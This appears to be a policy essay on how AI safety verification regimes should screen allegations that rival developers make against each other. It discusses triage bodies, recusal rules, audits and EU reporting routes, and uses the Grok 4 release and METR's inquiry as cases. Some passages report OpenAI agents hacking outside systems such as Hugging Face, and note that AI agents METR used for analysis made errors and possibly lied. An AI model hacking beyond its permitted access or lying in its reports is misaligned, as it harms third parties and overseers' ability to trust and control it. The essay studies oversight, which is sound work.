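# Screening competitor-sourced allegations in AI safety verification regimes

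## What a competitor-sourced allegation is and why it needs screening

An allegation that an AI developer has broken a safety commitment is competitor-sourced if it comes from a rival developer, the rival's staff, or someone the rival pays or encourages. The rivals are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have promised regulators, the public and to some extent each other that they will test their models, secure them and report accidents. A verification regime is the set of rules, bodies and checks for finding out whether developers keep those promises.

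Rivals can be unusually well-informed witnesses. They hire each other's engineers, try each other's products on the day of release, and know from their own work roughly how long a serious safety test takes. But they also gain if a competitor has to stop, so a regime that accepts their reports needs a triage body, an organisation that receives and sorts them. It closes some reports, asks for more information on others, and checks or investigates the rest. The reporter is whoever files a report, and the accused developer is the company it concerns.

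### What developers have promised

The earlier promises were voluntary. At a White House meeting in July 2023, several companies promised to publish safety reports on their most powerful new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group that included xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover assessing risks and being open about the results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

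Legislators have since made part of this binding. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains the rules for laboratory staff. California's SB 53 applies its strictest tier to "large" developers, which have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow that framework. In the European Union, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of a Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance by other means. So a rival who says a company ignored its own published framework may be alleging a breach of law, even though the rival was never a party to the promise.

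On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors. None of these gives one signatory a way to report another. The companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards. The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

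Promises that depend on what rivals do have gone less far. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 12 September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether the company keeps its commitments and can report incidents.
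2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that the industry should slow down, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman also said that OpenAI would admit evaluators. The plan gives those evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked for legislation that would include such evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.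 Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*) and delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

These are parallel promises. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a contract between the companies would run into antitrust law. American courts usually condemn an agreement among competitors to restrict output without hearing any justification for it, and a joint pause is in form such an agreement. The features that would make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification, consequences for defectors) would also prove that an agreement existed. A channel for reporting a rival's breach is another such feature. Nine days after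 Amodei's essay, the press was reporting an antitrust suit in which the plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company illegally coordinated a slowdown (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Altman thinks work on safety need not wait for one.

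### Five routes for a rival's allegation

A rival's allegation can reach a triage body by five routes, which differ in how much the reporter is likely to know and how easy it is to tell that a rival is behind the report.

The plainest form is a formal complaint by the company itself. Its lawyers have read the complaint and its officers have signed it, so there is somebody to hold responsible if it turns out to be invented. The evidence is often weak, because a company seldom sees inside a competitor and often has to infer what happened from published documents, a model's behaviour or the timing of a release.

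A rival's staff may instead make an allegation in public, in an interview or on social media. They may be speaking for themselves, and no one has filed anything. The triage body then has to decide whether to open a case on its own initiative, after the allegation has damaged the accused developer's reputation.

A former insider who now works for the rival can offer first-hand knowledge, which neither of those can, but that knowledge starts to go out of date the day the person leaves. The new employer benefits from the report whether or not it asked for one, and the reporter may have left on bad terms or still owe the old employer a duty of confidence.

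A competitor-sourced allegation is harder to spot when it comes from a current insider whom a rival has encouraged or paid. It looks exactly like ordinary whistleblowing, and its evidence may be the best of all because the insider still has access. Payment gives the insider a reason to select and to exaggerate, although it doesn't make a document false. It also raises the question of whether the rival was really buying trade secrets.

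Finally, a rival may fund a research institute, campaign group or law firm that files allegations in its own name. The connection between the rival's interest and the allegation can be weak. A group that gets a tenth of its budget from one developer may have formed its view of another independently, and its staff may not know who the donors are.

Commercial ties complicate all five. Some critics see even Amodei's call for restraint as an attempt to gain market position; the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said it would concentrate power with Anthropic. Berkowitz notes that Musk, who endorsed the call, sells Anthropic data-centre capacity on a large scale. A rival that is also a supplier may lose money if the company it accuses has to stop training.

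### The Grok 4 case

The best-known example so far came by the second route. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests, limits and dangerous abilities. An earlier version of Grok had just caused a scandal by praising Hitler. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that he had been reluctant to comment because "I work at a competitor", but that "it's not about competition". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* collects the allegations he and others made. Barak complained that xAI had published no system card and no information on tests for dangerous capabilities, that the chatbot gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training.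 Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and documented the findings, while xAI did not.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had done no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. Nolan reports that xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed or was coming.

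Outsiders could check some of these claims immediately. Anyone could see that there was no system card, and anyone with an account could try to get dangerous advice out of the model. An anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong did so and reported "no meaningful safety guardrails". Marks also pointed to examples of Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions; xAI acknowledged this behaviour and changed the model's instructions. But only people inside xAI knew whether the company had tested the model before release. The one who spoke was an ally of xAI, paid or unpaid, and the critics worked for its rivals.

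xAI published a model card for Grok 4 dated 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the release. It contained results of tests for misuse, deception and knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. This supports Hendrycks's claim that xAI tested the model at some stage, but it doesn't show what testing xAI had done by early July. The complaint about missing documentation still stands. Whether the delay broke the Seoul commitments is less clear than the critics' tone suggests, because the commitments set no deadline for documenting a particular model and made exceptions for sensitive commercial information.

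A triage body would have missed a real lapse if it had dismissed the matter because the critics worked for competitors. It would probably also have been wrong to treat Marks's broadest claim as proven and act against xAI for doing no testing. Because Barak was open about his employer, readers knew which of his statements to check for themselves, though his openness did not settle the facts.

### Two errors and who pays for them

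A triage body can err by acting on a false report or by ignoring a true one. Each mistake harms different people, and this affects which one the body will be tempted to make.

When the body acts on a false report, the accused developer is harmed first. Its engineers spend weeks answering questions, outsiders see confidential material, customers and investors hear rumours, and in the worst case a training run is halted. The reporter's company benefits from the delay. False reports can also make AI development less safe. Anthropic has warned, in a passage that Felstead quotes, that a slowdown which lets "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. A careless developer would cause such a slowdown if it halted a careful one with a false accusation.

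When the body ignores a true report, most of the harm falls on people outside the dispute. Developers that kept the same promise also lose out, since they gave up time that the violator did not, and the reporter learns that speaking up was pointless. Something similar may have happened inside OpenAI. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The warnings came from employees, not a rival, and the damage was small, but one of the victims was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that had no say in how OpenAI handled the warnings.

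By default, a triage body will face much more pressure over acting on a false allegation than over ignoring a true one, at least until an accident happens. A wrongly accused developer knows it has been harmed and can hire lawyers, while the people endangered by an ignored warning usually never learn that there was one.

No single standard of proof suits every response to an allegation, because some responses do more harm to an innocent developer than others. Let *p* be the chance that a report is true, *C* the harm from taking a step against an innocent developer, and *L* the harm from failing to take it against a guilty one. The step is worth taking when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). Suppose that missing a breach does 20 units of harm. A document request that does 1 unit of harm to an innocent company is then justified once the chance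 of truth passes about 5%, while a halt to training that does 10 units needs about 33%. Nobody has real figures for this formula, and it ignores strategic behavior. A rival who knows that a 5% chance triggers a document request can file many weak reports to overwhelm its competitor with requests, so reports need screening before even a minor check.

### Where the existing practice comes from

AI developers have little experience of screening each other's accusations, so most of the usable practice comes from elsewhere. The EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learned of through their work, including former staff, contractors and job applicants. The reporter must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true at the time of reporting. A reporter who meets that test keeps the protection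 even if the information proves wrong and, under the Directive's recitals, even if the motive was bad, which matters a good deal when the reporter has joined a competitor. Kodama and Chen note that from August 2026 the protection extends to breaches of the AI Act for employees whose contracts come under EU law, and the European AI Office has an online tool for such reports. The Directive is meant for individuals and offers little to a company that complains about another company.

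Company ethics hotlines are telephone lines and web forms through which employees, and often suppliers, report misconduct. Many firms hire an outside contractor to run them. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committees of listed companies to have a procedure for confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. Hotlines are a useful model because they receive enough reports to measure things that nobody in AI can measure yet, especially the substantiation rate, which is the share of investigated reports that prove wholly or partly true. However, the typical hotline reporter works for the same employer as the accused and has a personal stake, such as a grudge or a possible promotion, while a rival developer has a commercial one.

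Anti-doping comes closer on motive, since an athlete who reports a rival may move up a place on the podium. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) maintains the code that sports bodies and governments follow, monitors whether they comply, and runs its own investigations. The International Testing Agency manages testing and other anti-doping work for international sports federations and at the Olympic Games, and UK Anti-Doping is the United Kingdom's national body. All three take tips from athletes, coaches and the public. After a credible tip, a testing agency can collect urine or blood from the athlete within days. An AI triage body has no equivalent sample to collect when a developer is accused of skipping a test. Embedded evaluators with access to the company's records would be the nearest substitute.

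### Developer A and Developer B

In a hypothetical case, Developer A and Developer B are frontier developers of similar size. Both have signed an agreement that requires each developer to test its newest model for the ability to evade monitoring, and to record the result, before any training run above a certain size. An independent triage body receives reports of breaches.

On 20 March, A files a formal complaint alleging that B began a large run at the start of the month and skipped the test. A's main source is an engineer who left B in February, joined A two weeks later and received shares in A on arrival. The engineer remembers an internal schedule for the run that set aside no time for the test, but left B before the run was due to start. The complaint also includes an estimate by A's own analysts that a data centre B rents has drawn close to full power since 1 March. A plans to release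 its next model in May, and a halt at B would give A the market to itself for some weeks.

B may have skipped the test. It may also have done the test in January under another name, or added it to the schedule after the engineer left. Or B may have begun a run too small for the agreement to cover and used the extra power to serve customers. A's complaint, as filed, is consistent with all of these.

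## Choosing who does the screening

Whoever receives Developer A's complaint decides whether Developer B spends the next month answering questions, and each company will suspect the screeners of favouring the other. Outsiders can't observe a triage body's motives, but they can ask four questions about its set-up, and the answers are a fair test of its neutrality:

- Who appoints its leaders? People who owe their posts to one developer have a reason to go easy on it.
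- Who pays for it? Money matters most when the payer can withdraw it after an unwelcome decision, so a fixed levy on all developers is safer than a yearly gift from one.
- Who can read the raw reports? These contain names and technical details that the body would remove before passing anything on. A developer with access could identify the source or learn a rival's secrets.
- Who can overturn a decision not to investigate? Closures seldom draw a protest, so a mistaken one stays buried unless someone outside can reopen the file.

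### Who receives reports in aviation and sport

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for pilots and can suspend their certificates. In 1975 it set up a programme to collect reports of near misses and other hazards, but soon concluded that people would not confide in the agency that punishes them. It therefore asked NASA, a research organisation with no power over pilots, to act as an "honest broker", as NASA's *ASRS* recounts. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and NASA now does the same job for the railway regulator.

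The FAA pays for most of ASRS, which seems to count against it on the payment test, but as a safeguard the FAA generally can't read the raw reports. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA does not ask for them and NASA does not hand them over, unless a report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA returns the strip with the reporter's name to the reporter and keeps no copy. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association that legislation names NASA as the recipient, so the FAA can't simply move the work to a more compliant contractor.

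An AI triage body could copy that separation between the funder and the files, but not the whole design. ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts look at each report within five working days, and NASA later removes the names and destroys the originals. Removing names works because reporters typically describe a hazard or their own mistake, and a report of a confusing runway marking is just as useful without them. But an allegation that a developer skipped a test is useless without the developer's name. ASRS also never has to decide whether to investigate someone, because it has no authority to correct problems and instead alerts an organisation that does.

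The International Testing Agency handles accusations, and the sports federations that use it may well prefer a year without scandals. Under its *Proactive Reporting Policy* (2023), the agency therefore runs its intelligence work "in full autonomy" from the federations and need not tell them who made a report. Only its intelligence experts read the original reports, and they share nothing with the target of an allegation unless the law requires it.

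The agency does less well on the other tests. A federation that dislikes its decisions can look for another provider. Its experts alone decide whether to act on a report, and the procedure doesn't provide for outside review of a refusal. They can pass intelligence to WADA, but they choose what to send.

Since December 2025 the International Testing Agency (ITA) has had a separate hotline for complaints about its own people, including conflicts of interest and attempts to influence its work. The *ITA Ethics & Compliance Hotline Reporting Policy* (2025) gives the first review to the agency's compliance department and reserves some cases for an independent Ethics Panel. A body that screens allegations against AI developers needs a similar hotline. Otherwise an accused developer that suspects a screener of helping a rival can only go to court or to the press. Ideally the body's independent panel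 would also do the first review, since the ITA's compliance department can close a complaint before the Ethics Panel sees it.

UK Anti-Doping instead shares the work with Crimestoppers, a charity with decades of experience of anonymous tips about crime. Crimestoppers manages the online form and the phone line, while emails go directly to UK Anti-Doping (UK Anti-Doping, *Report doping*). Crimestoppers guarantees anonymity, though reporters can leave their details if they want a follow-up (Crimestoppers, *Protect Your Sport*). UK Anti-Doping's *Standing up to doping* lists 185 reports in 2025, 92 through the form and 11 by phone, so 56% of the total came through Crimestoppers.

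The arrangement protects identities but does not improve the quality of decisions, because UK Anti-Doping's own intelligence team assesses every report. The *UKAD Whistleblower Policy* (2020) allows only that team, the director of operations and, if necessary, the chief executive to learn who a whistleblower is, unless the whistleblower consents in writing or the law requires disclosure. A charity that received reports for an AI channel would likewise reassure a frightened engineer, but would do little to reassure a developer that expects bias from the people who assess those reports.

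WADA can at least investigate UK Anti-Doping. In March 2021, after media reports, it opened an inquiry into allegations that the British agency had let British Cycling analyse riders' samples privately in 2011, at a laboratory without WADA accreditation. Oversight that depends on media reports is slow, so the power to reopen closed reports should come with a regular procedure for using it.

### The candidates in AI

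Nobody has yet built a triage body for rivals' allegations about AI safety. Four kinds of organisation could take on the work.

| Candidate | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Who would read raw reports | Who could reopen a closed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The EU budget | Staff of the office that enforces the AI Act | The office itself; the European Ombudsman can criticise a closure but not reverse it |
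| Government AI institute | A minister or agency head | Taxpayers | Its own staff and anyone else the law lets in | Whoever the law names |
| Frontier Model Forum | Rival developers | Mainly the same developers | Staff who answer to a board of rivals | The same board |
| Independent evaluator | Its own board | Mostly donors | Its own staff | Nobody, unless a contract or law provides for it |

The AI Office has the most power. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission set up the tool inside the office in November 2025 to support enforcement, and the Commission also examines complaints that companies file by other routes. The same institution can therefore receive an allegation, demand documents and impose a fine, so no information is lost in a handover. In *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission promises internal procedures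 to protect reporters' identities, but the Commission itself maintains any separation between the people who read reports and the people who bring cases.

The FAA's experience is a reason not to combine screening with enforcement, though a weaker one for rivals' reports than for insiders'. Pilots stayed silent because they feared punishment for their own errors. An engineer who helped skip a test has the same fear, but a rival accusing another developer does not. With rivals, the greater risk is that an enforcement office looking for a case against a particular developer will give a weak complaint too much weight.

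A government AI institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is closer to NASA's position. It has technical staff who test models, and it doesn't fine anyone. But it needs developers' cooperation for its ordinary work, and its minister may be seeking investment from one of them. Foreign developers may not trust it at all. WADA's recent history suggests that such political pressure can be heavy. *Political interference 'frustrating' for WADA* (The Express Tribune, 2025) reports that Gunter Younger, WADA's director of intelligence and investigations, told AFP that politics had grown from about 20% of his work to 80%. Critics had accused WADA of favouring China. An American institute handling a complaint about a Chinese developer, or the reverse, could expect at least as much political pressure.

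The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which developers work together on safety. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If the Forum screened a member's allegation against xAI, which has no seat on the board, employees of six of xAI's competitors would oversee the screening. If one member accused another, both would have a vote unless they stepped aside, and the other four would still compete with the accused.

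The Frontier Model Forum does show that rivals can exchange sensitive information. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. They have since traded collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and the Forum's *Progress Update* credits its legal and technical arrangements with protecting intellectual property and keeping the exchange within antitrust law. The listed categories do not include allegations of broken commitments, which would be much harder to add because an accusation always hurts one member, whereas all members benefit from hearing about a new jailbreak.

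Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another industry body, as OpenAI confirmed in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers. FINRA is also funded largely by fees from the firms it oversees, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. The AI companies intend to launch their body without government oversight, and hope to do so by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would therefore lack government supervision, the part of FINRA's design that most helps it meet the fourth test.

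For now, the United States is relying on such arrangements. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September accord as a continuation of self-regulation, with independent audits. It therefore matters how well an outside evaluator can establish facts inside a developer.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR is a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, went to OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days but spent six there over three visits. METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August.

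METR needed the extra visits because of how OpenAI had chosen the evidence. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. In its draft reports, METR questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data and how complete it was. OpenAI invited the team back and eventually shared 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search, including some the team already had. METR then randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript each came from. It estimated from this sample that its collection covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A triage body that asks Developer B for its test records should run a similar check, since a company under suspicion will naturally start with the documents that help it.

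The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems itself, and had to ask for any further data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. That sum is more than an eighth of the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for its 2025 financial year, so a triage body on a similar budget could not afford many investigations of this size.

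OpenAI had a good deal of control over the terms. It set the dates that METR could examine. The two agreed on seven questions, six of them close to METR's own published list and one added at OpenAI's request. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were adequate. METR could describe the terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

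METR was open about the remaining limits. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made errors that METR took some time to notice, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. METR also wrote that it depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This affected its judgment calls in drafting and negotiating the redactions, although it stands by its conclusions.

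On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, and suggested that legislators should compel this for serious incidents. METR also wants more access, and its proposals, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, include letting outside experts run the models involved and analyse training data.

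The criticism of the terms is fair, but in six days METR established a great deal that no outsider could have learned from published documents. When the allegation comes from a rival, getting the developer's consent is a harder problem than the terms. OpenAI had something to gain from an outside account because the Hugging Face attack was already public, but a developer that has quietly skipped a test gains nothing by inviting METR in. Developers would have to agree in advance to admit an evaluator chosen by the triage body, or a law would have to require it. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do the job faster, as long as the developer can't remove them when an allegation arrives.

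METR's work is also fact-finding, which comes after someone has decided that a report deserves investigation. The most defensible arrangement with the organisations that exist would assign screening to a government institute or a new body with no power to punish, fact-finding to an evaluator and any penalties to a regulator. A small panel with no ties to any developer could reopen closed reports. The drawbacks are delay at each handover and some risk that every organisation assumes another is dealing with the problem.

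### Rules for the people who screen

Few people can judge whether Developer B's test was genuine, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer, advised one or applied for a job at one. Screeners therefore have to disclose their ties and step aside when those ties matter. Anti-doping does this on a large scale. The International Testing Agency (2025) took more than 400 doping control officers, who collect athletes' samples, through over 20,000 conflict-of-interest questions.

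Recusal needs to be wider for a competitor-sourced allegation than for an ordinary complaint, because two companies have a stake. If developer A complains about developer B, nobody who used to work for either should screen the complaint. Shares in any developer are also a problem, since a halt at B helps all of B's competitors. The simplest rule is that screeners own no shares in any frontier developer and sell what they have before they start.

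A reasonable starting point would be to make screeners wait two years after leaving a developer before handling a case that involves it, and one year after leaving the screening body before joining a developer whose case they handled. Without the second limit, a screener who hopes for a job at a developer may treat it leniently even if it pays them nothing. Longer bans would make the body more independent but would also drive away many of the engineers it needs, so it should pay people during the waiting period.

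The screeners should protect trade secrets in both the complaint and the answer. A's complaint contains an engineer's memory of B's internal schedule, and B's answer may reveal the size and purpose of a training run. The screeners should keep the two sets of documents apart, show B only the questions it has to answer and never show A the reply. UK Anti-Doping can give whistleblowers progress reports and tell them the outcome, which is considerate to an athlete who took a risk. The same updates could reveal to a rival developer when B intends to train its next model. They might also create an antitrust problem, because competitors would learn each other's production plans through the triage body. Until the case is over, the body should tell A little more than that its report arrived and whether it was closed or pursued.

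Every decision to proceed or close should come with written reasons. WADA learned this after it decided in 2021 not to appeal China's clearing of 23 swimmers who had tested positive. When the decision became public in 2024, WADA appointed Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, to review it. He cleared WADA of bias, but a working group then had to address weaknesses in WADA's procedures. The *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation Report* (2024) recommends files with a fixed structure, a summary and a running chronology, and an interim process for getting high-risk cases to the investigators. Such a file lets a later reviewer see what the agency knew when it decided, without relying on people's memories.

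For A's complaint, the reasons might take half a page. They would identify the commitment at issue, set out the gaps in the engineer's account and the power estimate, and note that a dated test record from B could settle the matter. The body should require as much writing to proceed with a complaint as to close it. If only one of these decisions needs a memo, busy staff will tend to choose the other.

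### Auditing the screen

An outside review is the most familiar kind of audit. WADA's *Annual audit conducted by the Independent Supervisor* (2020) describes one, in which an independent supervisor examines the agency's investigations department every year. That year's supervisor, Jacques Antenen, commanded the police in the Swiss canton of Vaud, and according to WADA he rated the 14-person department as exceptional. Such an auditor can find out whether staff followed their procedures, obeyed the law and protected people's privacy, but is much less likely to show that a closed allegation was true, because the file usually lacks the evidence that would prove it. WADA also has a say in its own audit, because the supervisor reports to its director general and executive committee, and the public sees the conclusions only after the committee has approved the report.

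Regrading tests the screening decisions. An auditor draws closed reports at random, removes the reporter's name and employer, and gives them to a second screener who doesn't know the original result. The auditor should mix in some reports that the body pursued, or the second screener will guess that every report was closed. If the second screener would have pursued 4 of 40 closed reports, the disagreement rate among all closed reports is probably between 3% and 24% (a 95% confidence interval), which is too wide for fine comparisons. Even with no disagreements in the sample, the rate could be as high as 9%. A body with only a few dozen reports a year should regrade all of them.

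The most useful comparison is between rivals' reports and everyone else's. If the second screener would reopen a much larger share of rivals' reports than of other reports, the first screeners have probably been dismissing them because of who sent them. Some difference is legitimate, because knowing the source can help a screener judge what the reporter could have seen. Hiding the source may also fail, since there are so few frontier developers that a technical description can reveal who wrote the report. Two screeners can also agree and both be wrong, because they read the same limited information. To find out how many closed reports were true, the body would have to request a small number of documents in a few randomly chosen cases. It would also need to keep the original reports, which ASRS destroys.

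Publishing figures takes little effort and lets outsiders notice when a channel stops working. UK Anti-Doping's yearly count of doping reports rose from 75 in 2021 to 211 in 2024, then fell to 185 in 2025. *UKAD sees rise in doping reports* (2026) lists 125 for the first half of 2026 and records that the reports contributed to three of the agency's four sanctions, led to 17 extra tests and helped it disrupt nine suspected doping activities. It omits handling times, which would show whether reports sit unread and whether allegations about the largest organisations take longest.

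Figures like these can't show whether the decisions were right. A fall in reports may mean less doping or less trust, and 17 tests from 125 reports could reflect careful or timid screening. Staff can also improve their handling times by closing difficult cases early, so the body should publish separate times for closed and pursued reports. In AI, there may be so few reports that the figures identify people. If a triage body announced that it had received one report in March about a skipped test, B would know that someone had reported it and might work out who. Publishing yearly totals some months late would reduce that risk.

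## Deciding who may report through which channel

The complaint against Developer B could come from Developer A, a company with lawyers and a product to sell, or from the engineer who saw B's internal schedule and now works for A. A triage body could give both reporters the same form, or it could run separate channels for insiders, companies and the public, each with its own conditions.

### One door or several

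A single channel spares reporters from classifying themselves. In the EU, someone who finds a chatbot dangerous has to work out whether the fault lies in the product or in the underlying model before choosing a form, and may give up after guessing wrong. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes insiders at frontier companies who wanted one dedicated place where they could be sure that reporting was allowed. AIWI is a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, and it gave the AI Office limited advice on its channel. A single channel also makes it easier to notice when a company's complaint and a supposedly independent tip came from the same person.

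The case for separate channels is that reporters face different risks. An insider may lose a job or be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and so needs secrecy and legal protection. A company risks less, so the verification body can reasonably ask it to identify itself and present its evidence.

Separate reporting channels also help keep trade secrets from rivals. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a law protecting every employee disclosure about frontier models would let a company steal a competitor's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone with access to them. A formal government channel would reduce this risk, particularly if the law protected only disclosures made through that channel.

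But if a company has to sign and substantiate its claims while an individual can report anonymously, a rival with a weak case has a good reason to let an employee submit it anonymously.

It is better to receive all reports at a single address and then sort them into separate tracks. Reporters explain who they are and how they got their information, and a screener decides which rules apply. The EU Whistleblower Directive already requires some of this. An authority that can't deal with a report must pass it securely to one that can and tell the reporter, and staff who receive a report through the wrong channel must forward it unaltered.

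### The AI Office's three routes

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers against providers of general-purpose AI models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Reports can reach the office by three routes, which depend on the AI Act's distinction between a model, such as GPT-6, and an AI system, a product such as ChatGPT that uses a model.

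**The whistleblower tool** is for individuals with a professional connection to a provider. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes Commission guidance that mentions current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. AIWI adds suppliers and people who work outside the EU. Whistleblowers may report any alleged breach of the AI Act within the office's remit, including breaches of the duties on models, and practices that endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. They don't need definite proof. When the tool opened in November 2025, three members of staff received all the reports and needed the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with third parties. According to Pingen, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether it should handle the matter,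 and normally gives feedback within three months.

Any person or company can file an Article 85 complaint, but they must give a name and contact details, state the country where the incident occurred, and describe the alleged infringement in detail. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that the law seems to require no damage or particular interest, so a company could file a complaint against a competitor.

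The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* restricts what people may complain about much more than who may complain. It accepts complaints only about AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, describes the two main groups: systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The tool does not take complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on models. The AI Office treats complaints as confidential and needs the complainant's consent before referring one to a national authority. The original text of the law, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, requires authorities to take complaints into account in their surveillance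 work but does not require them to investigate each one.

**The Article 89(2) complaint** covers Articles 53 to 55, but only downstream providers may file it. These are companies whose AI systems run on a general-purpose model, usually someone else's. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists the duties they can complain about. For the most advanced models, these include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The complainant must explain why it counts as a downstream provider, give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the claim, and sign the form.

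PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, reports from the channel's privacy statement that the Commission can share the file containing that form with its other departments, national authorities and outside experts. The accused company also gets access to the file when it exercises its rights of defence. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case. A small firm that depends on its supplier's model is therefore likely to hesitate before signing.

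### Which routes a rival can use

| Reporter | Whistleblower tool | Article 85 complaint | Article 89(2) complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | No, individuals only | Yes, about certain products but not about duties on models | Only if it is also a downstream provider |
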